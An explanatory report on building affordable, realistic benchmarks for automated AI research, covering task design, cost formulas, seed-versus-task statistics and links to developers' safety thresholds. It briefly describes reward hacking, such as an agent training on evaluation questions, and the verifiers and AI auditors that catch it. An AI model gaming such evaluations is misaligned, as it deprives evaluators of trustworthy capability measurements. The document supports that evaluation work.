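# Building affordable and realistic benchmarks for automated AI research

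## What AI research consists of and what a benchmark of it must measure

A benchmark for automated AI research is a set of research tasks, scored in a fixed way, that measures how much of the work of AI research an AI system can do by itself. In 2023 the best systems could complete only tasks that take a person seconds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the best systems complete research and development (R&D) tasks that take human experts hours to days, and that AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that years of progress happen in months or less. Much of the interest in these benchmarks comes from wanting to know how near this feedback loop is.

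### One task from start to score

PostTrainBench Lite is one of five tests of AI research ability in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. Each task starts from a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text but has had no further training to make it useful. The benchmark tests how well an AI can do that further training, called post-training. In one task, the AI has five hours to make a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as good as possible at GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems.

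The AI system that does this work is an agent, a model that works towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and the web. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. It passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. Without it, the model could only write text. The same model can score higher in one scaffold than in another, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the reasons why results from different set-ups are hard to compare.

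The agent receives one H100 (an Nvidia graphics processor, or GPU, used to train AI models), internet access and a store of public datasets. It decides what training data to build, which training method to use and how to configure it. It trains the small model, checks an intermediate result and uses what it finds to decide what to try next. One attempt by one agent at one task is a run. Since an agent may do well on one run and badly on the next, evaluators often repeat the task, and the repeats are called seeds. They measure computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Each run uses five H100 hours, so one pass through the test's twelve tasks takes 60 H100 hours, and three seeds of each task would take 180.

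When the time is up, a verifier scores the result. A verifier is a program that does this automatically, in this case by measuring how well the newly trained model performs on the target benchmark. OpenAI converts the measurement into a score with the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{trial}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

where $S_{\text{trial}}$ is the performance of the agent's model, $S_{\text{base}}$ that of the untouched base model, and $S_{\text{instruct}}$ that of a reference version which has already had post-training to follow instructions. Suppose the base model solves 40% of the problems, the reference 80% and the agent's model 70%. The score is then 30/40, or 0.75. OpenAI cuts off the scale at 0 and 1, so an agent whose model beats the reference gets the same 1 as an agent whose model only equals it.

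A second language model also checks the run for invalid strategies, such as training on the evaluation questions, and gives a 0 to any run it classifies as cheating. Getting a high score in a way the task did not intend is called reward hacking, and a verifier that checks only the final number would miss it.

NanoGPT, another test in the same suite, includes a human comparison. The agent again has one H100 and must change the code that trains a small language model so that training reaches a target quality sooner. The score is the share of the original training time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model in about 28% of the original time. That figure is a record, whereas a strict human baseline comes from experts who attempt the task under stated conditions, with a known amount of time and the same tools as the agent.

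### The jobs that make up AI research

Tuning a small model on one GPU is AI research, but it is a small part of what AI researchers do. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and which parts of it AI might take over. They described a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the result and starts again, with reading and informal discussion alongside. This loop can contain smaller ones, as when a researcher hits an unexpected bug halfway through an experiment and has to form and test hypotheses about its cause.

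Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important to a project, yet these seemed to take little dedicated time, and most of the working day went to engineering and debugging. All eight thought engineering was the easier part to automate. They expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging, with much less effect on creating hypotheses or analysing results. The obstacles they named were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. They disagreed widely about the pace of automation. Two predicted that within five years agents would implement whole experiments from a description in plain language. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant gave a productivity gain of 20–50% as an extremely optimistic upper bound.

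The optimists were closer to right about the pace of automation, since some research staff at leading companies now delegate all of their coding to AI. Later interviews agree with Owen's about the order in which research work will be automated. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 17 of whom described a progression from help with programming to systems that do research autonomously. Both samples are small, and the 25 researchers in the later study were drawn from 182 invited. The interviews are evidence of what researchers expect, which is weaker than a measurement of what AI can do.

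Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposed a more detailed breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The title refers to O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations by the tasks and skills they involve. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its entries are too broad for AI research. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

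The Epoch list has over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry about the proposal, names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each has its own inputs and outputs. For Run, the input might be a finished benchmark with its software, and the output a set of final results. Run divides further into three parts:

- monitoring training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems and bringing the run back to health;
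- keeping large clusters of hardware working and well used;
- keeping the systems that serve models to users stable and fast.

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times. They split work more finely where it calls for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do such work.

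They then rated each task by how far they think current AI automates it.

| Rating | Division of work between AI and people |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing and people do not use it |
| 1 | AI is an occasional convenience, for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
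| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are opinions, which Epoch AI calls "quite subjective", and how well AI performs each task still has to be measured separately. A more basic limitation is that the list describes how people do AI research now. An AI system may not need to write a memo summarising its findings if it can share them with other AI systems in another way. Progress might even come from methods completely unlike present research, which a list of human tasks would miss entirely.

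### How much of the work a score covers

PostTrainBench Lite covers only a narrow part of the six categories. The agent builds data and training code, runs short experiments and reads the results. OpenAI has already made most of the decisions by choosing the base model, the target, the time limit and the measure of success. The agent has nobody to communicate with. It uses one GPU, so it does not have to maintain a large cluster, and the finished model has no customers. OpenAI describes a similar limit for NanoGPT, where a good score indicates an ability to tune training code but does not demonstrate the ability to design and operate a training run at the scale of a leading model.

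The other three tests in OpenAI's suite add a little variety. In one, the agent writes and speeds up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. Another consists of 72 machine-learning competition problems, and in the last, the agent must find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's internal research. All five give the agent a goal, so it never has to choose a research question. Chan and colleagues find the same bias across the field. Current evaluations mostly cover software engineering, while real research has ambiguous objectives, longer time spans, coordination across projects and messier feedback. The researchers want more tests of generating and selecting ideas. Tests of leading a research programme are even rarer.

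Denain, Kwon and Ho contrast fine-tuning a small GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success. An agent could become excellent at the first task without getting any better at the second. A score on the easy task is still informative about the hard one if the two skills improve together, but showing that they do requires evidence beyond the score itself.

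Scores can also understate what a system can do. Nobody helps the agent during a benchmark run, which therefore resembles level 5 on the Epoch scale. A system that fails at level 5 may already do large parts of the same job at level 3, with a researcher directing it. Five of Owen's eight participants had this kind of use in mind when they suggested measuring how much AI tools raise researchers' productivity instead of testing agents on their own.

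### Forecasts and safety thresholds

Forecasters are one group that could use a list of AI research tasks. According to Epoch AI, much forecasting of AI progress consists of extending a trend line. Some forecasters extend the growth of computing power. Others extend the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. The scenario *AI 2027* used that trend to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", as a step towards automated research. Both trends are easy to measure but only indirectly related to what forecasters want to know. Epoch AI calls relying on such trends "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A list of tasks would at least show which tasks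 a rising score does not cover. Forecasters could also extrapolate the share of listed tasks that AI has automated, though they would still have to work out which of those tasks an intelligence explosion requires.

AI developers are the other main users, because their safety policies call for stronger precautions once models can do enough AI research. Anthropic's models cross the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, or the company expects it to, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling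 researchers' productivity, which may not double progress. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise has one level for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for full automation.

A benchmark of five-hour tasks can inform a judgment about these quantities but cannot measure any of them. OpenAI ties a score to a threshold more directly with a debugging test of 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to resolve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which is below the level that OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability in AI self-improvement. Chan and colleagues intend their proposed measures partly for policymakers who must decide what AI companies should report, but warn that raw benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away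 it is.

### Realism and cost

Epoch AI's essay *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) says that a comprehensive suite of AI research benchmarks would be a leading indicator of an intelligence explosion. It names two obstacles to building one, realism and cost.

Realistic benchmarks are hard to build because the most consequential AI research happens inside a few companies, and outsiders can see little of it. A university group that wants to test the monitoring of a very large training run has probably never monitored one. Outsiders may have even less access in future. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep these models internal, outside evaluators would lack access to both the strongest systems and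 the work those systems do.

Research at a realistic scale is expensive because it uses many GPUs for a long time. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more, over 400 times as long as a run of PostTrainBench Lite, and it uses far more than one processor. Epoch AI judges that providing such resources for a benchmark is expensive at some scales and impractical at others. Making the task smaller reduces the cost, and OpenAI did this by cutting the time limit from the full PostTrainBench's ten hours to five. How well small experiments predict the results of large ones is an open question in AI research itself. Chan and colleagues note in their September paper that low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but also that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

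The two obstacles do not always occur together. Many debugging tasks require searching through large amounts of code and records but don't require new infrastructure, so a test made of real bugs can be close to real work without a large cluster. OpenAI was able to build such a test because it had real bugs to use.

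## What an evaluation costs and how statistics can reduce the bill

A test built from real bugs spares the evaluator a large cluster, but GPUs are only one item on the bill. Someone has to write the tasks, experts may have to attempt them, and every new model means another round of runs. The total is roughly

$$C = T\,b + H + M\,T\,n\,(u + g + r)$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks, $b$ the cost of building one task, $H$ the cost of the human baselines, $M$ the number of models and $n$ the number of seeds per task. Each run then costs $u$ for model usage, $g$ for GPU time and $r$ for grading. The evaluator pays for building and human baselines once. The cost of the runs comes back with every new model.

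Building a task means choosing a problem, preparing the data, writing the instructions and the verifier, and checking that an agent cannot get a high score by a trick. AI companies charge for model usage, usually per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An agent re-reads much of its own history at each step, so a run with twice as many steps can cost more than twice as much. The agent's experiments add the cost of GPU time. Grading costs little when a verifier does it, but a lot when an expert has to read a research report.

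### A worked bill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of eight AI research tasks that measures how well a model designs experiments. The paper includes enough cost figures to fill in most of the formula. The totals below are illustrative calculations from those figures and do not appear in the paper.

They estimate that each task took an average of 30 hours to design and implement, so eight tasks took about 240 hours. At $119 an hour, the rate they use for their experts' salaries, that work cost about $28,560. They also reviewed trial runs by agents, tried to break each task and had a person attempt it, and the 30-hour estimate may not include all of this work.

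The human baseline cost far more. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, and an expert run cost $9,123 on average, nearly all of it salary. If each expert made one run, the baseline cost $218,952. A run by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282, including GPU time. Six seeds on each of eight tasks make 48 runs, or $13,536. (Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, so its real bill covered 42 runs.)

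| Part of the bill | One model | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Building 8 tasks | $28,560 | $28,560 |
| 24 expert runs | $218,952 | $218,952 |
| Model runs at $282 each | $13,536 | $270,720 |
| Total | $261,048 | $518,232 |

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models. The right-hand column assumes that each costs as much to run as Opus 5.5, which is certainly wrong for individual models but shows how the split between expert and run costs changes as more models are tested. With one model, the experts account for 84% of the bill. By the seventeenth, the runs have cost more than the experts. A group that wants to test a single model once would save most by finding cheaper baselines, while a group that maintains a leaderboard for years would benefit more from cheaper runs.

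Cutting TasteVal's experts from 24 to the minimum of 16 would save about $73,000, but it would also lower the standard that models have to beat. TasteVal compares models with the best expert attempt on each task, and the best of three attempts tends to be better than the best of two.

The model's $282 covers up to 40 hours on an H100. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 hours cost $100, or about a third of the run's cost. Those hours include only the time when the processor is working. An evaluator who rents an H100 by the hour also pays for idle time, so a run that used all 120 hours of allowed wall-clock time would cost $300 in rent.

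Most of the rest is model usage, and engineering can reduce that cost a lot without changing the test. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn changed their scaffold to make better use of prompt caching, in which the provider stores the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges less to reread it. The usage cost of the tested model fell about fivefold, and its measured performance did not change. The design of the test also affects the cost. TasteVal gives the coding to a separate, fixed model, and when one model did both jobs, the average model usage cost fell from $190 to $101 per run.

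A verifier scores each TasteVal submission, typically in under ten minutes. An AI auditor then looks for reward hacking, and a person checks whatever it flags. If an expert instead spent five hours grading each run at $119 an hour, grading alone would cost $595, more than twice what the whole run costs now.

### When GPU time takes over

TasteVal's tasks are small by the standards of AI companies. If each run used 3,000 GPU-hours instead of 40, the GPU cost would rise from $100 to $7,500, and 48 runs would cost $360,000. A more ambitious test could plausibly need runs of that size. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time when they tried to discover a new training method. OpenRSI, an open research group, has previewed a benchmark with three sample tasks that are larger still, needing between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours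 per run. The full PostTrainBench of Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) is at the small end of the range.

| Task | H100 hours per run | GPU cost per run | GPU cost of 48 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 10 | $25 | $1,200 |
| TasteVal | 40 | $100 | $4,800 |
| Larger task, for illustration | 3,000 | $7,500 | $360,000 |
| Largest OpenRSI sample task | 20,864 | $52,160 | about $2.5 million |

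All rows use a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. If model usage stayed at about $182 per run, GPU time would make up 98% of the cost of a run that used 3,000 GPU-hours. Model usage would probably rise somewhat, because an agent with more computing power has more results to read. It might not rise in proportion to GPU time, since an agent can start a long training run with a single command and wait. At this scale, doing fewer runs would save far more than prompt caching, which would barely reduce the total cost.

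### What general agent benchmarks cost

Most published figures on the cost of testing agents come from tests of coding, web browsing and customer service, where agents need few or no GPUs and model usage is the main expense. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine such benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. The average cost of running one agent on a whole benchmark ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, to over $450 for Online Mind2Web, which tests website use. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

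In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used the leaderboard's records to calculate a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight of its benchmarks. (The itemised costs cover seven, and their medians add up to $790.) On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold. Newer models have costs of a similar order per task on the full 500 tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a public leaderboard on which one pass by three leading models cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026.

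Spending more does not reliably improve results. Kapoor and colleagues compared versions of the same model with less and more reasoning, and in 21 of 36 comparisons more reasoning did not improve accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the ninefold gap cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone. Prices also change quickly, so an old dollar figure can mislead anyone planning a budget. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release.

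Mistakes also add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues had to throw out a set of customer-service evaluations they had already paid for because they found that the scaffold contained examples from the test. An evaluator can repeat a run that costs $2, but the same mistake on a research task with 3,000 GPU-hours per run would waste hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is a good reason to read the records of one or two trial runs before paying for the rest.

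### More tasks or more seeds

An evaluator with money for 48 runs could run eight tasks six times each or 48 tasks once each. Suppose that a model has its own average score on each task, and that each run lands above or below that average by chance. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ be the variance of the averages between tasks and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ the variance between runs of the same task. The variance of the model's overall score is then

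$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{T\,n}$$

Extra seeds reduce only the part that comes from chance within a task. Extra tasks reduce both parts.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between tasks and 0.20 between runs. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the overall score, is then as follows.

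| Tasks | Seeds per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 0.110 |
| 8 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.106 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 | 0.080 |
| 48 | 1 | 48 | 0.052 |

Running eight tasks with six seeds each instead of one multiplies the cost of the runs by six but removes only about a seventh of the error. Even an infinite number of seeds would leave an error of 0.106, because eight tasks are a small sample of AI research. Using the same 48 runs on 48 different tasks, with one seed each, cuts the error by more than half.

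TasteVal is much like this example. Its main measure is the compute multiplier, the compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing eight tasks from the original eight, with repeats allowed, then drawing runs within each task the same way. They report that the choice of tasks contributes most of the uncertainty, and the multipliers for single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many tasks.

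Those extra tasks are expensive. With 30 hours of building and three expert runs, a new TasteVal task would cost about $31,000 before any model attempted it, so going from 8 tasks to 32 would cost about $740,000. One more seed on all eight tasks costs only $2,256 per model. If adding a task costs $F$ and a run costs $c$, the number of seeds that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}\sqrt{\frac{F}{M\,c}}$$

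With one model and the standard deviations from the example, the best number of seeds per task is about seven, close to the six that Jaffe and Sherburn used. With 20 models it falls to between one and two, because all the models share the cost of a new task but each needs its own seeds. It falls to the same range with one model if each run takes 3,000 GPU-hours. The usual advice to add tasks before seeds is therefore most reliable when runs are expensive or there are many models to test, and least reliable when every task needs its own human experts.

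The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work that interests the evaluator, but benchmark builders rarely choose tasks at random. They prefer problems with quick, clear scores, and adding more problems of the same kind does not correct that bias. The formula also describes only one model's score. When two models attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so part of the uncertainty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their models' errors are highly correlated, so they trust the trend across models more than any single multiplier.

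### Running a subset of the tasks

Ndzomga looked for a way to drop tasks from a benchmark without changing how its agents rank. The proposed rule keeps only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier agent runs. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, cannot distinguish between agents. The information from a pass-or-fail task is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and less than 0.05 when $p$ is 95%.

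The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of eight benchmarks. The reduced and full rankings remained similar, with an average correlation of 0.94 (1 means an identical order) and a minimum of 0.87. Random subsets did well on average, but their correlation fell as low as 0.54. Keeping only the hardest tasks worked worst because agents that fail every task get the same score.

Scores were harder to predict than rankings. When Ndzomga predicted full scores for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, even the best selection methods explained only 65% of the variation between agents. This may not matter to a buyer who wants to know which of two agents is better, but AI companies' safety thresholds concern how much a model can do, which a ranking doesn't show. Ndzomga advises against using the method for absolute claims about capability.

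The rule also failed outright on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where only 4 of 65 tasks fell in the middle range. Research benchmarks would often have too few tasks left as well, since cutting eight tasks by 44–70% leaves between two and five. Estimating which tasks to keep also requires complete results from about five to ten agents. Many research tasks have continuous scores, which Ndzomga did not study. Such scores reduce the need for the rule because they can distinguish two agents on a task that neither has fully solved.

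Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how soon an evaluator could have stopped and still reached the full benchmark's conclusion that agent A is ahead of agent B. Huang took completed results and revealed them in many random orders. A partial run counted as sufficient if it gave the wrong answer in at most 5% of cases in either direction, covered the different groups of tasks, and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided.

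| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | more than 95% |

On SWE-bench Verified, running a quarter of the tasks kept wrong conclusions rare, but only because the method left 94% of the comparisons undecided. The share of tasks needed also depends on how large a lead matters. If A's lead matters only when it is at least ten percentage points, 35% of SWE-bench Lite is enough.

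Huang also tested running the cheapest tasks first. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but running only those tasks left out whole areas of the benchmark and led to wrong conclusions. In both comparisons where one agent was actually more than ten points ahead, the partial run did not detect the difference. The test covered only four agents, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The risk is clear in AI research, though, because the cheapest tasks there are those with the smallest experiments.

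Under Huang's main decision rule, even tau-bench and AppWorld required about 70 and 90 tasks, several times as many as a research benchmark with 8 to 20 tasks has. With so few tasks, an agent can win most of them by chance. Suppose a new agent and an old one are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of winning any task. The new agent still wins at least six of eight tasks 14% of the time, and at least seven 3.5% of the time. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the new agent is better therefore needs it to win at least seven of the eight. With 20 tasks, 15 wins are enough. With four tasks, the new agent wins all four by chance 6% of the time, so no result would be convincing on the count of wins alone. Counting wins also ignores the size of each win, which is information that a benchmark with only eight tasks needs.

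### Stopping runs early

An evaluator can also keep every task and shorten the runs. Shi and colleagues describe a software repair in which the agent made its only code change, which was correct, at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45. An evaluator who knew the correct fix could have stopped the run at step 23, about halfway through.

EarlyEval automatically decides when to stop an agent's run early. It uses two small statistical models trained on records of earlier agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. Their inputs include how often the agent edits files, which errors it meets and whether it repeats itself. After each step, both models estimate how likely their outcome is. If either estimate passes a threshold, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result.

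On SWE-bench Verified, this stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps. The predictions were correct 95% of the time, and an agent's success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. Across the three benchmarks Shi and colleagues tested, it saved 13% to 26% of steps and up to 44% of the tokens the model had to read. Lower thresholds saved more but distorted the results more.

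EarlyEval was much better at predicting failure than success. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, only 69% of its success predictions were correct at the chosen threshold when the scaffold was new to it. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools, its confidence was almost never high enough to predict success. Shi and colleagues also had about 7,000 or more finished runs from each benchmark to train on. TasteVal has at most 960 runs, 48 for each of 20 models, and at $282 a run, 7,000 would cost nearly $2 million.

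Research tasks are also difficult because a run can keep improving until the end. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of runs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Stopping every run at that point would save a quarter of the GPU budget, but it would miss more improvements from the newer model than from the older one and so understate progress. A predictor trained on older models could make the same mistake by learning that a run without progress after 30 hours is finished.

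Early stopping could save the most money on expensive tasks, but these have the fewest past runs from which to forecast a final score. Cutting a quarter of the compute from 48 runs of 3,000 GPU-hours each would save $90,000. For such tasks, it is safer to stop runs that have plainly broken down, for example when an agent has repeated the same failing command for hours. The evaluator can see this in the run's record without forecasting the final score.

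### Predicting agent scores from cheap questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid agent runs altogether. They started with 19 benchmarks of short questions on subjects such as logic, coding and following instructions, typically costing about a cent per question. For each of four expensive agent benchmarks, they searched for the 100 short questions that best predict a model's score on that benchmark. They then fitted a regression, a formula that adds up a model's results on those questions after giving each a weight. To test it, they left out one of their 14 models at a time and predicted its score from the other 13.

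The predictions missed the real score by 3.8 percentage points on average and put 84% of pairs of models in the right order, for less than 1% of the cost of the full evaluation. Ranking was least accurate on SWE-bench Verified, with 79% of pairs in the right order, even though the average error was only 2.1 points. Small errors can change the order when models have similar scores.

The questions don't have to resemble the tasks whose scores they predict. SWE-bench Verified consists of text and code, yet 65 of the 100 questions the method selected for it involve images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions happen to separate leading models well, while nearly all the models can already do the basic coding. The method works as long as models that get better at the image questions also get better at repairing software. If a company trained its next model heavily on visual puzzles,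 the model's predicted score for software repair could rise without any improvement in that skill. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used.

TasteVal gives a reason for caution in forecasting research performance from general benchmark scores. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one general score. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index until December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since then. A forecast fitted to the older models would have badly underestimated the newer ones, and in a safety evaluation underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating. Evaluators can still use cheap questions to decide which models deserve a full evaluation, or which version of a model to test during development.

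None of these methods reduces the cost of the human baseline, which is the largest expense for a small benchmark with few models. For 8 to 20 research tasks, the dependable savings come from better caching, a cheaper scaffold, fewer seeds when runs are expensive, and comparing models on the same tasks.

### Whether rising costs matter

An expensive benchmark can still be good value. On an Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski and Greg Burnham, who build benchmarks there, accepted that tests become more expensive as AI systems can do more impressive work. Adamczewski argued that the answers also become more valuable, because it matters more what a powerful system can and cannot do. If every other benchmark were saturated, with the best systems scoring too close to the top to tell apart, the one team with a working test would have something very valuable. Burnham suggested measuring benchmark spending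 as a share of AI companies' revenue. By that measure, the sums in this field are tiny. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the whole TasteVal bill for one model is less than 0.003% of that revenue, and 48 runs of OpenRSI's largest sample task are 0.025%.

AI may also reduce some of the costs. Adamczewski guessed that it doubles his speed in building benchmarks, though he added that people are bad at estimating this. Many people can also work in parallel to add tasks. Burnham recommends giving an agent one sample task by hand before building the rest, so that the team learns early if its idea is already too easy. For a benchmark with TasteVal's costs, this trial would take about 30 hours of work and a few hundred dollars in runs, before the team commits more than $200,000 to human experts.

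The argument is convincing about the total value of good benchmarks but less complete on who pays for them. For a company, $360,000 of GPU time can be a negligible expense, while a university group may have to give up the project. Ndzomga points out that the roughly $40,000 bill for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard was already a barrier for independent researchers and small laboratories, and it covered only one run of each agent on each benchmark. If evaluations grow with the revenue of AI companies, those companies will be the ones able to afford them, and they have an interest in the results. Independent evaluators will need either outside money for large runs or research tasks small enough to fit on a few GPUs.

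## Shrinking research tasks to fit one or a few GPUs

In most affordable benchmarks, the agent works on a small model or dataset for a few hours, starting from code that works but performs badly, and a verifier measures the improvement. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven research-engineering tasks of this kind, such as speeding up a low-level GPU program and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Each task provides a machine with one to six H100s and a way to check the score. Under the same conditions as the agents, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of these, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution, so the tasks were hard but possible.

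With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. The 32 hours are a total over separate attempts, of which only the best counts. The agents submitted solutions over ten times as fast as people did. Most scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and on the GPU program two models beat all nine experts who tried it.

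People no longer have a clear advantage on longer tasks. On TasteVal, where a run can use 40 GPU-hours, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempts with less than half their compute, although a separate model did its coding. *OWE-Bench* (2026) has agents do all the work on long engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 44.2%. On every task, at least one of Fable 5.2's eight attempts beat the baseline, but its best attempts averaged only 68.3%. On the machine-learning tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 53.2%.

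### Inside an AutoLab task

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 tasks from problems that researchers and engineers had encountered in their own work. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on the same tasks, five of them newer than any in *AutoLab*'s evaluation, and includes the full instructions for one task.

In that task, the agent starts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads both images and text, compressed to fit on one GPU. The agent has to improve the model's performance on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, using about 5,900 training problems from three sources, which cover geometry diagrams, competition mathematics and charts. It trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers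 more likely.

The agent may edit only the training script and the reward functions. It has eight hours on one L40S, a cheaper Nvidia card than the H100, and no internet access. For example, it might notice that the reward function rejects "1/2" when the stored answer is "0.5", fix that, train the model and run a local test of 20 MathVista problems and 10 general questions about images. If accuracy improves, it keeps the change and looks for another.

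When the agent has finished, the verifier tests the model on 100 MathVista problems that the agent has not seen. As in PostTrainBench Lite, the score is the share of the gap between a baseline accuracy and a reference accuracy that the model has closed. The baseline is 0.20, and the reference, set by a human-written solution, is 0.65. A model that solves 56 of the 100 problems scores (0.56 − 0.20)/(0.65 − 0.20), or 0.8. The score is zero if accuracy on general image questions has fallen by more than 10%, which stops the agent from improving the model's mathematics by sacrificing its general image understanding.

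The tests are small enough for luck to affect the scores. An accuracy of 56% on 100 problems has a standard error of about five percentage points, or 0.11 on the task's scale. On the local test of 20 problems, the standard error is 11 points, so an agent can easily keep a change that didn't help. A model's score on one task is also weak evidence of its general ability. In Xu and colleagues' evaluation, MiniMax M2.7 averaged 0.93 on this task and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84, but over all 36 tasks MiniMax M2.7 averaged 0.27 and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68.

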